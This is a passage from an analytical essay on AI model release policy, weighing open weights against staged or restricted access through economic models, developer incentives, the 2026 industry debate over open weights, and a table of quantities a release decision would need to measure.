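Suppose the leader is at 10 and a follower at 6. If the follower would gain 2 by publishing its model and the leader would gain 1, the gap would narrow from 4 to 3, so the follower has reason to publish. If the leader would gain 1 by publishing its own model and the follower would gain 3, the gap would narrow from 4 to 2, so the leader keeps its model closed. A leader that withholds a capability should therefore expect developers behind it to publish whatever they have, and adversaries can use those models too.

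*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for flaws. If the law makes the bank pay for more of the harm from a breach, the bank repairs more flaws, but an attacker who expects the repairs strikes sooner. A defensive window, when the bank has access to the AI and the attacker does not, reduces this problem. Whether withholding, staged access or immediate release is best in the model depends on how much others would gain from early access.

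Commey also assumes that groups find substitutes independently of one another, but a strong open model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day it is published. After that, the important difference is how long each takes to put it to use. Commey tested these delays and found that immediate release with safeguards beat the window only if defenders were quicker than sophisticated adversaries.

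Finally, the model leaves out sabotage of data centres by rival states and government shutdowns of services. A developer that feared either would have to add the resulting losses to the totals.

### Why a developer may choose badly

Commey's model adds up the effects on society as a whole, but the developer decides whether to restrict access. Restricting access brings the developer subscription revenue and usage data and keeps customers dependent on it, whether or not anyone is safer as a result. A developer that earns this revenue but doesn't bear the losses of those who go without the capability's defensive uses may restrict access too much.

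Suppose, with invented numbers, that restriction earns a developer 50 and release earns it 20. Release would also bring other people 60 in benefits from better protection and 20 in harm from misuse. Society would be better off with release, which has a total value of 60 compared with 50 for restriction, but the developer earns more by restricting.

A developer can also release too much. Publishing weights may attract customers to its other products, set an industry standard or undercut a competitor that sells access. If release earned the developer 70 and misuse cost other people 150, the developer would gain by publishing but society would lose. Weak liability law makes both mistakes more likely because other people bear the cost.

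Landolt and colleagues note that a laboratory may also end a defender-first window sooner than would be best for society, because it considers its own losses from delay when it sets the length.

Developers' decisions so far fit both these commercial motives and honest caution. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that developers whose model led the best open model by 10 points on a 100-point scale were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish its weights. A bigger lead makes paid access more valuable, but it also means that publishing the weights would add more danger.

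Commercial motives seem clearer among companies that do publish. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to the developer. They conclude that companies publish mainly because outside developers' work helps them improve their next models. If these preliminary estimates are right, a company may stay open only as long as it needs that help.

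This could be a reason for governments to require openness. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example in which such a rule raises welfare from about 60 to 194. But its measure of welfare includes only companies' profits and customers' gains, and leaves out misuse, which is the largest cost of minimally restricted weights in Commey's baseline.

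Companies argued over these questions publicly in July 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that many other companies signed, said open weights would spread the gains from AI, strengthen competition and equip defenders. Some signatories, such as Nvidia and Amazon, sell the chips or computing power that open models need. Google and OpenAI signed too, although they depend on closed models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), this left Anthropic alone in defending the closed-model business.

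In a post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei replied that the company had never called for a ban on open weights and considered harmless open models a public good. But he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions before release.

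Both sides had money at stake, which is a reason to check their claims but does not make them false. On defence, Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison of software flaws with viruses supports the letter's position on software and Amodei's on biology.

### What a release decision would have to measure

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and that nobody has measured. The right-hand column says why the available evidence isn't enough.

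| Quantity | Why current evidence falls short |
|---|---|
| How long sophisticated adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route | AISI's lag of four to seven months for open models compares release dates, not the time an attacker needs |
| How long it takes different defenders to get a substitute they can legally use, and at what cost | A price per token leaves out hardware, staff and legal limits |
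| How long defenders take to turn access into installed protection | Glasswing's figures count fixes released, not fixes installed |
| How many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do | The best-known attacks involved groups that were already skilled |
| How much extra protection wider access produces, and whether the capability is cheaper to use for attack or defence | More users add protection only if they deploy it |
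| How often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defenders, how quickly it can lift them, and whether sensitive data can stay with the defender | The Hugging Face break-in is a single case |

A developer could start measuring some of these quantities with ordinary records. If half of its partners had installed their protection four months after getting access, μ would be about 2.1 a year, assuming a constant rate. The others are harder to measure. Adversaries do not report when they obtain a model, so estimates of λ would have to come from intelligence agencies, criminal markets and tests of what each new open model can do. To learn how much safeguards hinder defenders, researchers could give matched teams the same simulated break-in and have some use a hosted model and others a model they run themselves.

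Commey recommends that a developer write down its estimates and the evidence for them before each decision. The developer should base the end of a defender-first window on results, such as tested patches and protected systems, not on a date alone. Commey also recommends stating in advance what would make the developer reconsider, such as the release of a strong foreign model, a large fall in the cost of running one, the discovery that users are removing safeguards, or a failure to deploy the protection that justified the delay.
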